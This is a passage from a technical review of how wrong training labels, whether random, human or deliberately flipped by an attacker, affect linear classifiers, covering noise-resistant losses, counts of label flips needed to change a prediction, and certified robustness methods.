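With the ordinary logistic loss, a badly mislabelled point pulls on the classifier more than twice as hard as a correctly labelled point near the boundary, but with shifts the two pull equally hard.

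Tibshirani tested both models on simulated data and on recognising people's names in text. The table gives accuracy for the simulations and the F1 score for the text. The F1 score combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. All the test inputs were unaltered.

| Source of wrong labels | Ordinary logistic regression | Flip probabilities | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
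| Simulation, 30% of negative labels flipped at random | 79.55 | 87.14 | 81.11 |
| Simulation, one block of negative examples mislabelled | 87.11 | 91.15 | 91.65 |
| Wikipedia text, one paid annotator | 81.19 | 81.17 | 83.22 |
| News text, a rule-based program | 77.12 | 77.05 | 78.06 |

When its assumptions held exactly, the flip-probability model did best and estimated the flip probabilities correctly. On text, both probabilities fell to zero during training, which turned the model back into ordinary logistic regression. New starting values and stronger penalties did not help.

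Tibshirani suggests that the Wikipedia text had too many features. With 393,633 features and 224,002 training examples, the learner could usually fit a wrong label by adjusting one of many weights, whereas raising a flip probability would have affected every example in the class. A model of wrong labels may therefore have no effect when the classifier can fit every training label, which is when wrong labels can do the most hidden harm.

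The shifts can also indicate which points are mislabelled. In one set of 62 tissue samples, biological evidence suggests that nine have the wrong label. The method gave seven samples a nonzero shift, all of them among those nine.

### Guarding against errors or discounting them

The ramp loss and the flip-probability model discount examples that disagree strongly with their labels, on the assumption that those labels are already wrong. The method of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, with its flip cost κ, does nearly the opposite, penalising examples that agree very strongly with their labels to guard against further errors. If the toy message is mislabelled, this method leaves its loss at about 7, while the ramp loss cuts it to 1.

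Discounting works when most labels are right and the errors stand out, but it can fail when many errors are consistent with one another. Tibshirani describes masking, in which several mislabelled examples move the boundary so far that none of them looks unusual any more, and swamping, in which they make correct examples look suspicious. Suppose 60% of the copies of a spam campaign are labelled legitimate in the training data. A classifier that learns from them scores the campaign as legitimate, and the ramp loss then ignores the 40% with the right label.

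The rule-based program in Tibshirani's test missed 37% of the names. Tibshirani thinks it tended to miss similar names together, and such consistent errors may explain why the shifts helped less there. The shifts can still help when errors are consistent, as they did in the simulation with a mislabelled block, where they raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

Discounting can also discard rare but correct examples. An unusual message may be the first of a new campaign, and a learner that ignores it won't recognise the next one. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, tested a crude form of discounting in neural networks trained on correctly labelled pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 88.9% with ordinary training but 30.9% when training ignored the 20% of examples with the highest loss.

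Discounting poorly fitted examples too heavily can also make the classifier overconfident. Zetterqvist and colleagues weight each example by exp(−loss/α), scaled within each labelled class, so a smaller α discounts these examples more. They prove that for logistic regression with normally distributed classes of equal covariance, a suitable α recovers the coefficients that clean labels would give. But with one feature and α at most 1, the learned coefficient grows without limit under mild conditions. In their setting, label noise mainly shrinks the coefficient vector, so the correction improves the predicted probabilities more than the position of the boundary.

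### Noise-resistant losses in 2026

Bounded losses are now common in research on SVMs. *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines* (2026) reviews several and finds practical drawbacks. One has corners that complicate training, for instance, and two make nearly every training point a support vector, meaning a point with a nonzero α in the SVM's dual form. *Sparse and robust geometric twin support vector machine via asymmetric RoBoSS loss* (2026) starts from a smooth bounded loss:

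L(u) = c(1 − (au + 1)exp(−au)) for u = 1 − m above zero, and 0 otherwise

Here c sets the upper limit of the loss and a sets how fast the loss approaches it. The paper describes this loss as robust to noise but unstable when the training sample changes, and proposes an asymmetric version.

*Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) tested another bounded loss by adding wrong labels to a breast cancer dataset and the australian dataset. The test measured only standard error. Accuracy fell for every method as the noise increased, but it stayed higher with this loss than with the hinge, ramp and 0–1 losses.

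Experiments on neural networks give more mixed results. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 photographs, with ambiguous pictures more likely to be mislabelled. With 40% of labels wrong, accuracy was 72.88% for cross-entropy (the logistic loss for several classes) and 72.93% for a bounded alternative. Their own loss reached 75.49%, even though it grows without limit. For two classes, it is essentially a smoothed hinge loss, with a constant slope for every m below 1. Mislabelled examples don't stand out when they are ambiguous, so capping the loss removes little.

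A bounded loss can also be hard to train with. Jana and Ghosh report that networks trained with mean absolute error, which is bounded, reached 97.7% accuracy on correctly labelled handwritten digits but only 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among its ten classes.

Jana and Ghosh designed a family of losses to resist both wrong labels and attacks on inputs. The losses did well on three image datasets with up to half the labels wrong. To test resistance to attacks, they trained networks only on digit images altered to fool a different network, then tested them on similarly altered images and on unaltered ones. When one such attack was used to alter the training images, the best version of the loss got 65.8% of unaltered digits right, compared with 65.2% for cross-entropy. They tested the networks trained with wrong labels on unaltered images only, so the experiments don't show whether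 the new losses make those networks harder to fool.

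## How few wrong labels can change a prediction

The views described so far differ on how much harm a few wrong labels can do. One way to measure this is to look for the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to flip to change the predicted class of a single test input. In the searches by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, changing a prediction took between 49 and 139 flips on average, or 0.3% to 2% of the training set. Such a search shows that a certain number of flips is enough, but it doesn't prove that fewer would fail, which is much harder to prove for some learners than for others.

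### Counting flips for any linear classifier

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume the attacker knows that the learner will produce a linear classifier, but not which loss or penalty it uses. They look for the linear classifier that disagrees with the fewest original training labels while giving the test input the label the attacker wants. The attacker then flips those labels. This is the smallest number of flips that lets a linear classifier fit every label in the altered training set and give the test input the wanted label.

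One dataset contains about 1,400 training examples of the digits 0 and 4, written with an electronic pen. Relabelling two of the training examples from 0 to 4 can lead a linear classifier to classify one test example of a 0 as a 4. For some other test inputs, relabelling one training example is enough to change the prediction.

Under this definition, the attacker succeeds if at least one classifier that fits the altered labels makes the wanted prediction, even if the SVM would have chosen a different classifier. Attacking a hard-margin SVM may therefore take more flips than this count, but never fewer.

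The count can be too high for an ordinary SVM, which tolerates some misfitted labels. If no boundary separates the original classes, the count includes the flips needed to make them separable, whatever the test input is. An attacker can often change an ordinary SVM's prediction without these extra flips.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method solves every case. They show that it is at least as hard as vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that together touch every line joining two points.

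They turn a network into a training set by giving each point its own feature and an example labelled −1 that has only this feature. Each line becomes an example labelled +1 that has the features of its two end points and one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

If b is zero, the extra feature must then have a negative weight. A line's example can keep its +1 label only if at least one of its end points has a positive weight, which means the attacker has flipped that point's label. The flipped points must therefore include an end point of every line. Flipping a line's label instead does not reduce the number of flips needed, because flipping the label of one of its end points works equally well.

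The printed proof works only if b is zero. For a triangle of three points, it implies that the attacker needs two flips, but with w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = −2 the attacker needs none. Adding enough copies of an all-zero input labelled +1 repairs the proof, because these copies prevent b from being negative.

For small datasets, an integer programme can find the exact minimum. It has a variable δᵢ for each training label, equal to 1 if the attacker flips the label and 0 otherwise. With the constants that Gupta and colleagues used, and mᵢ measured against the original labels, it minimises Σ δᵢ over w, b and the δᵢ, subject to three conditions:

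- the test input's score, multiplied by the wanted label, is at least 10⁻¹⁰
- mᵢ + 1000δᵢ ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ for every training example
- mᵢ − 1000(1 − δᵢ) ≤ −10⁻¹⁰ for every training example

When δᵢ is 0, the second condition forces the classifier to agree with the original label, and the third has no effect as long as scores stay below 1,000. When δᵢ is 1, the third condition forces the classifier to disagree with the original label. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of examples, so for larger datasets Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound instead.

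For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve the programme for each part and add up the results. The best set of flips for the whole dataset also solves the problem within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum.

The upper bound comes from training an ordinary linear classifier on the original training examples plus copies of the test input with the wanted label, with one more copy than there are original examples. If the classifier gives the test input the wanted label, the number of original labels that differ from its predictions is an upper bound. The final bound is the lowest from ten such classifiers.

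### Results on 15 datasets

Gupta and colleagues calculated both bounds for every test input in 15 datasets. They highlight average upper bounds as low as 3% of the training labels, though the average for the pen-written digits is below 1%. The next table gives the results for seven of the datasets. For its last column, they flipped the labels that gave the upper bound, trained a new classifier and checked whether it made the intended prediction on the unaltered test input.

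| Dataset | Training points | Average upper bound | Share of labels | Wanted prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essay scores | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
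| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The low counts in the first four rows exaggerate the danger. In every case, some linear classifier makes the wanted prediction, but training usually produced a different one, except on the letters.

The high counts in the last rows probably understate the classifiers' vulnerability. For the film reviews, the standard deviation across 872 test inputs was only 24, so changing the prediction for almost any test input would take most of the 1,758 flips. Gupta and colleagues also ran the method of Yang and colleagues, which targets a specific learner, on the same reviews. It needed only 67 flips on average, about 1% of the labels, and the retrained classifier made the wanted prediction 61% of the time.

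The lower bounds do little to narrow the range. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one flip. One reason is that small parts are easy to fit. For example, splitting 6,920 film reviews with 768 features each into 20 parts puts 346 reviews in each. That is few enough for a linear classifier to fit any labelling, so no part needs a flip.

On the census data, the lower bound was above 500 flips for 5% of inputs, although the median bound was zero. These bounds apply only to learners that fit every label, so they don't guarantee that an ordinary SVM would withstand 500 flips.

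Before counting, Gupta and colleagues also tried the nearest-neighbour relabelling described earlier. This defence raised the average count on two datasets and lowered it on the other 13. They suggest that the flips that matter may not follow the nearest-neighbour structure. Another possible reason is that cleaner labels are easier to separate, so the attacker has to flip fewer labels to make an exact fit possible.

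### When sorting gives the exact answer

For an SVM with a small enough C, the minimum is easy to compute because the SVM is then the mean classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* gives a sufficient condition for an SVM without b. If the sum of |xᵢ·xⱼ| over all training inputs xⱼ, including xᵢ itself, is at most 1/C for every training input xᵢ, then every α equals C, whatever the labels are.

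Under this condition, every training input's score lies between -1 and 1, so no example reaches the flat part of the hinge loss.

The score of a test input x is then C times the sum of the terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and flipping a label reverses the sign of only its own term. The next table gives a made-up example with five training points and the test input (1, 0). The condition holds for any C up to 1/42.

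| Training input | Label | Product with the test input | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| (−3, 2) | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| (3, −3) | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The terms add up to 10, so the SVM predicts +1. Flipping a label lowers the total by twice its term, so the attacker needs flipped terms that add up to more than 5. The largest term is 4, so a single flip can't change the prediction. The two largest add up to 7, and flipping both labels brings the total to −4, so the minimum is two flips.

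With any number of training points, the attacker flips labels from the largest term down until the flipped terms add up to more than half the total. No smaller group can succeed, because at each step no other group of the same size has a larger sum.

Sorting also works for least squares at any penalty strength, because each score is a sum with one term per label. The terms depend on all the training inputs, so they take longer to compute. For logistic regression, the sorted count is only an approximation, even with a strong penalty.

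### Guarantees for larger training sets

A certificate is a proof that an attacker could not change a prediction by flipping any set of training labels up to a stated number. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such certificates for individual predictions.

Their classifier is based on an imaginary experiment. Suppose the learner flips every training label with probability q, trains a classifier, predicts the class of the test input and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class wins most often. If that class wins a share p of the time, no attack with r flips can change the prediction as long as

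r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

The formula works because a few deliberate flips barely change the distribution of labels that already contain many random flips. With q = 0.3 and p = 99%, it guarantees the prediction against four deliberate flips. With q = 0.45 and the same p, it guarantees the prediction against 80, but p is rarely that high when nearly half the labels are flipped at random.

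Smoothing usually requires repeated random trials, which leave a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided these trials by using least squares. Its score is a sum of independent random terms in the imaginary experiment, so a standard inequality bounds p.

In an experiment with pictures of dogs and fish, the classifier used features from a neural network. It was guaranteed to be correct on 81.3% of test images under an attack that could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. Smoothing lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%.

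Later methods certify an ordinary classifier exactly, without smoothing it. One used an integer programme for SVMs and could handle only a few hundred training points. The sorting method removes this limit if C is small enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* applies a multi-class extension of the sorting method to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The experiment used features that a network had learned without labels, and classified them with a very wide network that had no non-linear step and so was in effect linear.

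Some predictions on CIFAR-10 were guaranteed against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier method could not guarantee any prediction against more than 500 flips. It splits the training set into many parts, trains a classifier on each and lets them vote, so one flip can change at most one vote. With the new method, a single classifier trained on all the data had much higher guaranteed accuracy than a vote among classifiers of the same kind. The small C did not reduce accuracy much on CIFAR-10, but it could on data where the mean classifier does badly.

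Exact certificates for other learners are still limited to very small datasets. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes every training step of a linear SVM, the attacker's choices and the test in one optimisation problem. The result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. The problem is to find the attack that causes the most errors on a test set, not the fewest label flips that change one prediction.

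With 100 training points and nine features, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attack flipped five labels or fewer. There are already about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100. For larger attacks, it gave a valid but inexact limit on the damage.

### Flipped labels and altered inputs together

These certificates all assume that the test input is unaltered. A prediction can be safe from a label-flip attack and still become easier to change with an evasion attack. In the five-point example, w points along (10, 0), and the test input is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary. Flipping the first label turns w towards (2, −6). The prediction stays the same, as the certificate guarantees, but the distance falls to 0.32. An attacker with one flip and an attack budget of 0.5 can therefore change the prediction, although neither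 would be enough alone.

Sorting the terms no longer solves the combined problem in general, because each flip also changes the length of w by an amount that depends on which other labels the attacker flips.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives a combined guarantee for neural networks against an attacker who makes small changes to training and test inputs but doesn't change the labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also covers flipped labels. Its method follows training step by step and calculates a range for each weight that contains every value an attack could produce. It then checks whether any weights within these ranges, combined with any allowed change to the test input, would give the wrong prediction.

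When the attack budget limits the change to each feature, the final check for a linear classifier is a simple sum. For an input of the positive class, this is the sum of the smallest product of each feature and its weight that their ranges allow, plus the smallest possible intercept b. If the total is positive, no allowed combination of flipped labels and altered features can change the prediction.

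The guarantee is valid but can be much too cautious, because it allows combinations of weights that no single attack could produce. In one test, an SVM with ten parameters learned from 128 points, and the attacker could flip one label. The parameter ranges had a total width of 340 when the method calculated them step by step, which took about two seconds. Calculating each parameter's range exactly reduced the total to 15 but took 54 minutes.

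A larger experiment used retinal scans and retrained only the last layer of a neural network, in batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a new type of disease. On unaltered test scans, guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch. Altered test scans were much harder to protect. Even with no tampering in training, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought guaranteed accuracy below 50%, and it fell further as the attacker became stronger. A missing guarantee doesn't prove an attack exists, so the true accuracy may be higher.

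An exact answer to the combined question should be possible for very small datasets. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues explain that their optimisation problem can also let the attacker alter test inputs, but they did not include this in their experiments.

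## Whether it matters which labels are wrong

An attacker chooses which labels to flip in order to do harm. People who label training data make mistakes without meaning harm, but they mislabel some points more often than others. If the number of wrong labels is the same, do random errors, an attacker's flips or human mistakes do the most damage?

### What a set of errors has in common

For logistic regression, the identity for a single flip extends to any set of flips. Flipping one example's label adds m/n to the objective, so flipping the labels of a set F adds

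(1/n) [w·Σ yᵢxᵢ + b Σ yᵢ]

where both sums run over F and y is the correct label. Two sets of wrong labels therefore have exactly the same effect on w and b if they agree on these two sums. It makes no further difference whether the errors are clustered or scattered, or how far they lie from the boundary. The same is true of least squares and the mean classifier, which use the labels only through the averages of y and yx. It is not true of the SVM in general, because the slope that a flip adds to the hinge loss depends on m.

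When labelling errors are uniform, the mislabelled examples are a random sample of the training set, so their sum of yx points in roughly the same direction as the sum over all examples. For round classes this is the right direction for w, and the errors mainly shorten w. An attacker looks for examples whose sum is roughly perpendicular to that direction. The effect of human errors depends on what the mislabelled examples have in common.

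Manwani and Sastry give an example for least squares. They place 36 points evenly around a circle of radius 1, with positive labels on the upper half and negative labels on the lower half, and allow only boundaries through the centre. With correct labels, the boundary is horizontal and classifies every point correctly. They then flip labels with probability 0.4 on two arcs of six points each, from 15° to 65° and from 195° to 245°, and leave the other 24 labels alone. By their calculation the boundary turns by about 19° and misclassifies four points. (The weights they print match a flip probability of 0.35. At 0.4 the boundary turns by about 22° and misclassifies the same four points.)

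On average, 4.8 labels (13%) are wrong. Uniform noise at that rate would not turn the boundary. The errors in the two arcs turn it because the arcs lie opposite each other. Multiplying each point by its label moves the lower arc onto the upper one, so the errors on all 12 points push w away from the same direction, about 40° above the horizontal. If the lower arc ran from 295° to 345°, directly below the upper one, the sideways pushes would cancel and the boundary would not turn. Errors that are far from uniform can therefore be harmless if they balance in this way.

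In this example the damage is easy to see in standard error, which rises from zero to four of the 36 points. With an attack budget of 0.2, robust error rises from four points to six.

This example is consistent with a theorem by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), which covers noise whose flip probability depends only on the input and stays below one half. Under such noise, if a method's standard error approaches the best possible value on the noisy labels, it also does so on the correct labels. Least squares does not meet this condition, because its tilted boundary disagrees with 20% of the noisy labels on average, while the horizontal one disagrees with only 13%. A validation set with equally noisy labels would therefore reveal the tilt.

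This check can fail if no linear classifier is perfect. In another example from Manwani and Sastry, the true boundary is curved and the best straight one misclassifies two of 16 points. If three other points are often mislabelled, a boundary that misclassifies four points can look better.

They also tested uneven errors on the Iris flowers, using the same methods. They divided the flowers into four groups by their first two measurements and gave each group its own flip rate. The table shows average accuracy on the correct labels.

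| Flip rates in the four groups | SVM | Logistic regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in all four | 83.73% | 90.07% | 90.13% |
| 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 89.67% | 91.67% | 91.27% |
| 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 82.47% | 85.93% | 85.80% |

The last row has no more wrong labels on average than the first, because none of its groups has a flip rate above 30%. Logistic regression and least squares still lose about four percentage points more in the last row. The size of this gap is uncertain because the last row's results had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points across the ten training sets.

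### Mistakes on hard cases

Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on examples that are hard to judge. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) model this by dividing examples into easy ones, which everyone labels correctly, and hard ones, which annotators effectively label by coin toss. They ask how many easy test examples a classifier gets wrong because of the hard ones in its training set.

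If the learner minimises disagreements with the training labels, the worst case improves as the data grow. With 10,000 examples, 15% of them hard, the harm could plausibly affect about 1% of the easy ones.

The voted perceptron, an older linear method, can do much worse. It moves its boundary each time it misclassifies a training example, then classifies new inputs by a vote among all the boundaries it has had. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov place the hard cases far out on the positive side. When one of them is labelled negative, the boundary moves a long way towards it, because examples further out cause larger moves. They prove that some fixed share of easy positive examples is misclassified however large the training set is, assuming that the boundary can shift but not tilt. Perceptron methods handle uniform noise well, so the damage comes from where the errors are. *Some Empirical Evidence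 for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010) reports that label noise concentrated in hard cases occurs in real data.

Hard cases may also lie close to the boundary. Mohri and Zhong argue that annotators rarely mislabel unambiguous examples far from it. Errors near the boundary should be fairly mild for a linear classifier. They cancel little of the correct weight, and although they also push the weights sideways, this does lasting damage only if the pushes add up.

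An experiment with penalised logistic regression is consistent with this. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, started with 20 correctly labelled examples and let the classifier request 100 more labels, always for the examples it was least sure about. In one version, the requested labels were more likely to be wrong near a reference boundary taken from a different kind of classifier. In the other, every requested label was equally likely to be wrong, and the average share of wrong labels was about the same. Uy measured accuracy on correctly labelled test data, averaged over the two classes.

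In 24 comparisons on three datasets, errors near the reference boundary never did significantly more harm than uniform errors. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, they did significantly less harm at two noise rates, where accuracy was 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points higher. Uy does not identify the reason. The classifier requested labels near its own boundary in both versions, so the experiment did not compare near errors with distant ones.

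Some human errors are far from the boundary. When a spam campaign goes unreported, its messages are labelled as legitimate mail, though they may look nothing like it. They also resemble one another, so their effects on the classifier add up.

### Uniform errors and the worst placement

For interpolating classifiers, Paleka and Sanyal find a much smaller difference between random and chosen errors. They compare two training sets with the same share η of wrong labels. In the first, an adversary places N mislabelled points anywhere inputs can occur, and the rest of the m training points are random and correctly labelled. In the second, all T points are random and each label flips with probability η.

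Suppose the adversary's placement leaves a share V of all inputs within ε of a wrong label. The formal version of their Theorem 5 states that if

T ≥ (2m/V) ln(N/p)

then with probability at least 1 − p, uniform noise leaves at least V/2 of all inputs within 2ε of a wrong label. An interpolating classifier errs at every wrong label, so all of these inputs are vulnerable.

The proof works like that of their Theorem 2, but with balls of radius ε around the adversary's points. Discarding the nearly empty balls loses at most a fraction V/2 of all inputs, and each remaining ball very probably contains a randomly mislabelled point. Any two points in the same ball are at most 2ε apart, which is why the attack budget must be twice as large for random errors.

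Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning, but their theorem compares the two at equal rates of error, and uniform noise can require much more training data. If an adversary makes half of all inputs vulnerable by placing 100 wrong labels among 1,000 training points, the theorem requires about 30,400 training points for uniform noise to do comparable harm with 95% confidence. About 3,000 of those points would have wrong labels.

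Doubling the attack budget can also make a large difference. In the earlier example with 100,000 features and ten wrong labels, an attack of size 20 failed against almost every point, but one of size 40 would succeed against almost every point.

The theorem is consistent with the 2015 attacks, in which chosen label flips harmed SVMs far more than random ones. Those experiments measured standard error, and their linear SVMs could not have fitted arbitrary labels, because they had 500 training points and at most 124 features. The theorem also covers only inputs close to a mislabelled point, whereas chosen flips harm a linear SVM by turning its whole boundary, which affects inputs far from any mislabelled point.

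### Mistakes on unusual examples

Human labelling errors may do less harm than uniformly random ones if people mostly mislabel unusual examples. Paleka and Sanyal show this for long-tailed datasets, where many rare types of input together make up a large share of the data.

Suppose half of all inputs belong to ten common types and the other half to 10,000 rare ones. Each type is an interval on a line, and all inputs have the same correct label. An attacker can move an input by half the length of its interval, which is not enough to reach another type. Of the 2,000 training points, 200 are mislabelled.

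- If the errors are uniform, about 100 of them fall on the common types, roughly ten on each. Nearly every common input is then within reach of a wrong label, so any interpolating classifier has a robust error of about 50% or more.
- If all the errors fall on rare types, they affect at most 200 of the 10,000, which hold 1% of all inputs. A classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points has a robust error of at most 1%.

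Paleka and Sanyal tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of photographs with ten and 100 classes. Human annotators had relabelled both sets, getting about 9% of the labels wrong in the first and about 40% in the second. Paleka and Sanyal trained neural networks until they fitted every label, using the original labels, the human labels, or labels with uniform errors at the same rate as the human ones. They then searched for harmful changes to the test images, limiting how much each pixel could change.

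Robust error was higher with uniform errors than with human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The search can miss harmful changes, so the true robust error may be higher for all networks.

They tested the long-tail explanation with a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on a training example when that example is left out of training. The score is high for unusual examples. On CIFAR-10, the images that people had mislabelled had higher scores than average, as the explanation predicts. Human errors may also do less harm because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while uniform errors can also label a cat as a lorry. This second advantage would disappear with only two classes.

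The result may not carry over to linear classifiers, because the robust classifier in the long-tail example errs at isolated points, which a linear classifier can't do. Mislabelling unusual examples could even be worse than mislabelling common ones. In the earlier example of a rare word, one mislabelled spam message determined the word's weight. Twenty such messages, each with its own rare word, could give a spammer 20 words that make a message look more legitimate.

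### Linear classifiers trained on real mistakes

Email provides some of the best evidence on natural label errors. Sculley and Cormack found that noisy feedback could harm or even break leading spam filters, including recent winners of a filtering contest. But Cormack and Kołcz report that the best filters make fewer errors than the users whose labels they learn from. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained personal filters on the decisions of a filter that served many users, and the personal filters were substantially more accurate than the shared one. Natural errors can therefore do serious harm, but learning from many examples can partly correct them. These studies measured how well filters sorted ordinary mail.

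Research on language models is a second source of evidence. A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, trained to detect a property of a text from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or front-page headlines. In one set of experiments, they randomly flipped up to half of the training labels.

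One study compared logistic regression on all the activations with logistic regression on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers hoped that using a short list of meaningful features would make wrong labels harder to fit. On average, the 128 features gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

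These probes are promising for studying interpolation. The main model's activations contain several thousand numbers, and the standard training sets had at most 1,024 examples, so a probe with a weak enough penalty could fit every wrong label. But Kantamneni and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Shifting the boundary doesn't change AUC, and tilting can bring the boundary much closer to the data before AUC falls noticeably.

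They also found natural errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the disputed labels may be correct.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them on other sentences, using the majority vote as the correct answer. Logistic regression was about as accurate as the original labels, whereas the spam filters had been more accurate than theirs. On the sentences where the majority vote differed from the original label, logistic regression was considerably less accurate than the probe with 128 features, and a classifier based on a single feature did best.

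The test sentences were not in the training set, so logistic regression was not repeating labels it had memorised. It may have learned a pattern in the annotators' mistakes, if they regularly mislabelled the same kind of sentence. Errors spread uniformly at random contain no such pattern. The disputed sentences may also just be harder to judge from the full set of activations.

Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression to classify photographs, some of which people had also mislabelled, but they tested it on unaltered inputs, as in the tests on email and the probes. No published study appears to have measured the robust error of an SVM or logistic regression trained on data with natural label errors.

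The email data would allow a direct test, because volunteers and contest organisers labelled the same messages. A researcher could train logistic regression on the organisers' labels, on the volunteers' labels, and on the organisers' labels with as many random errors added as the volunteers made. The researcher could then use the distance formula to calculate how large a change each filter could withstand on correctly labelled messages.

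The volunteers mislabelled more legitimate messages than spam messages, which would probably shift the boundary towards legitimate mail and make evasion harder for spammers. But the content-dependent errors that Kolcz and Cormack found could tilt the boundary and offset that benefit.
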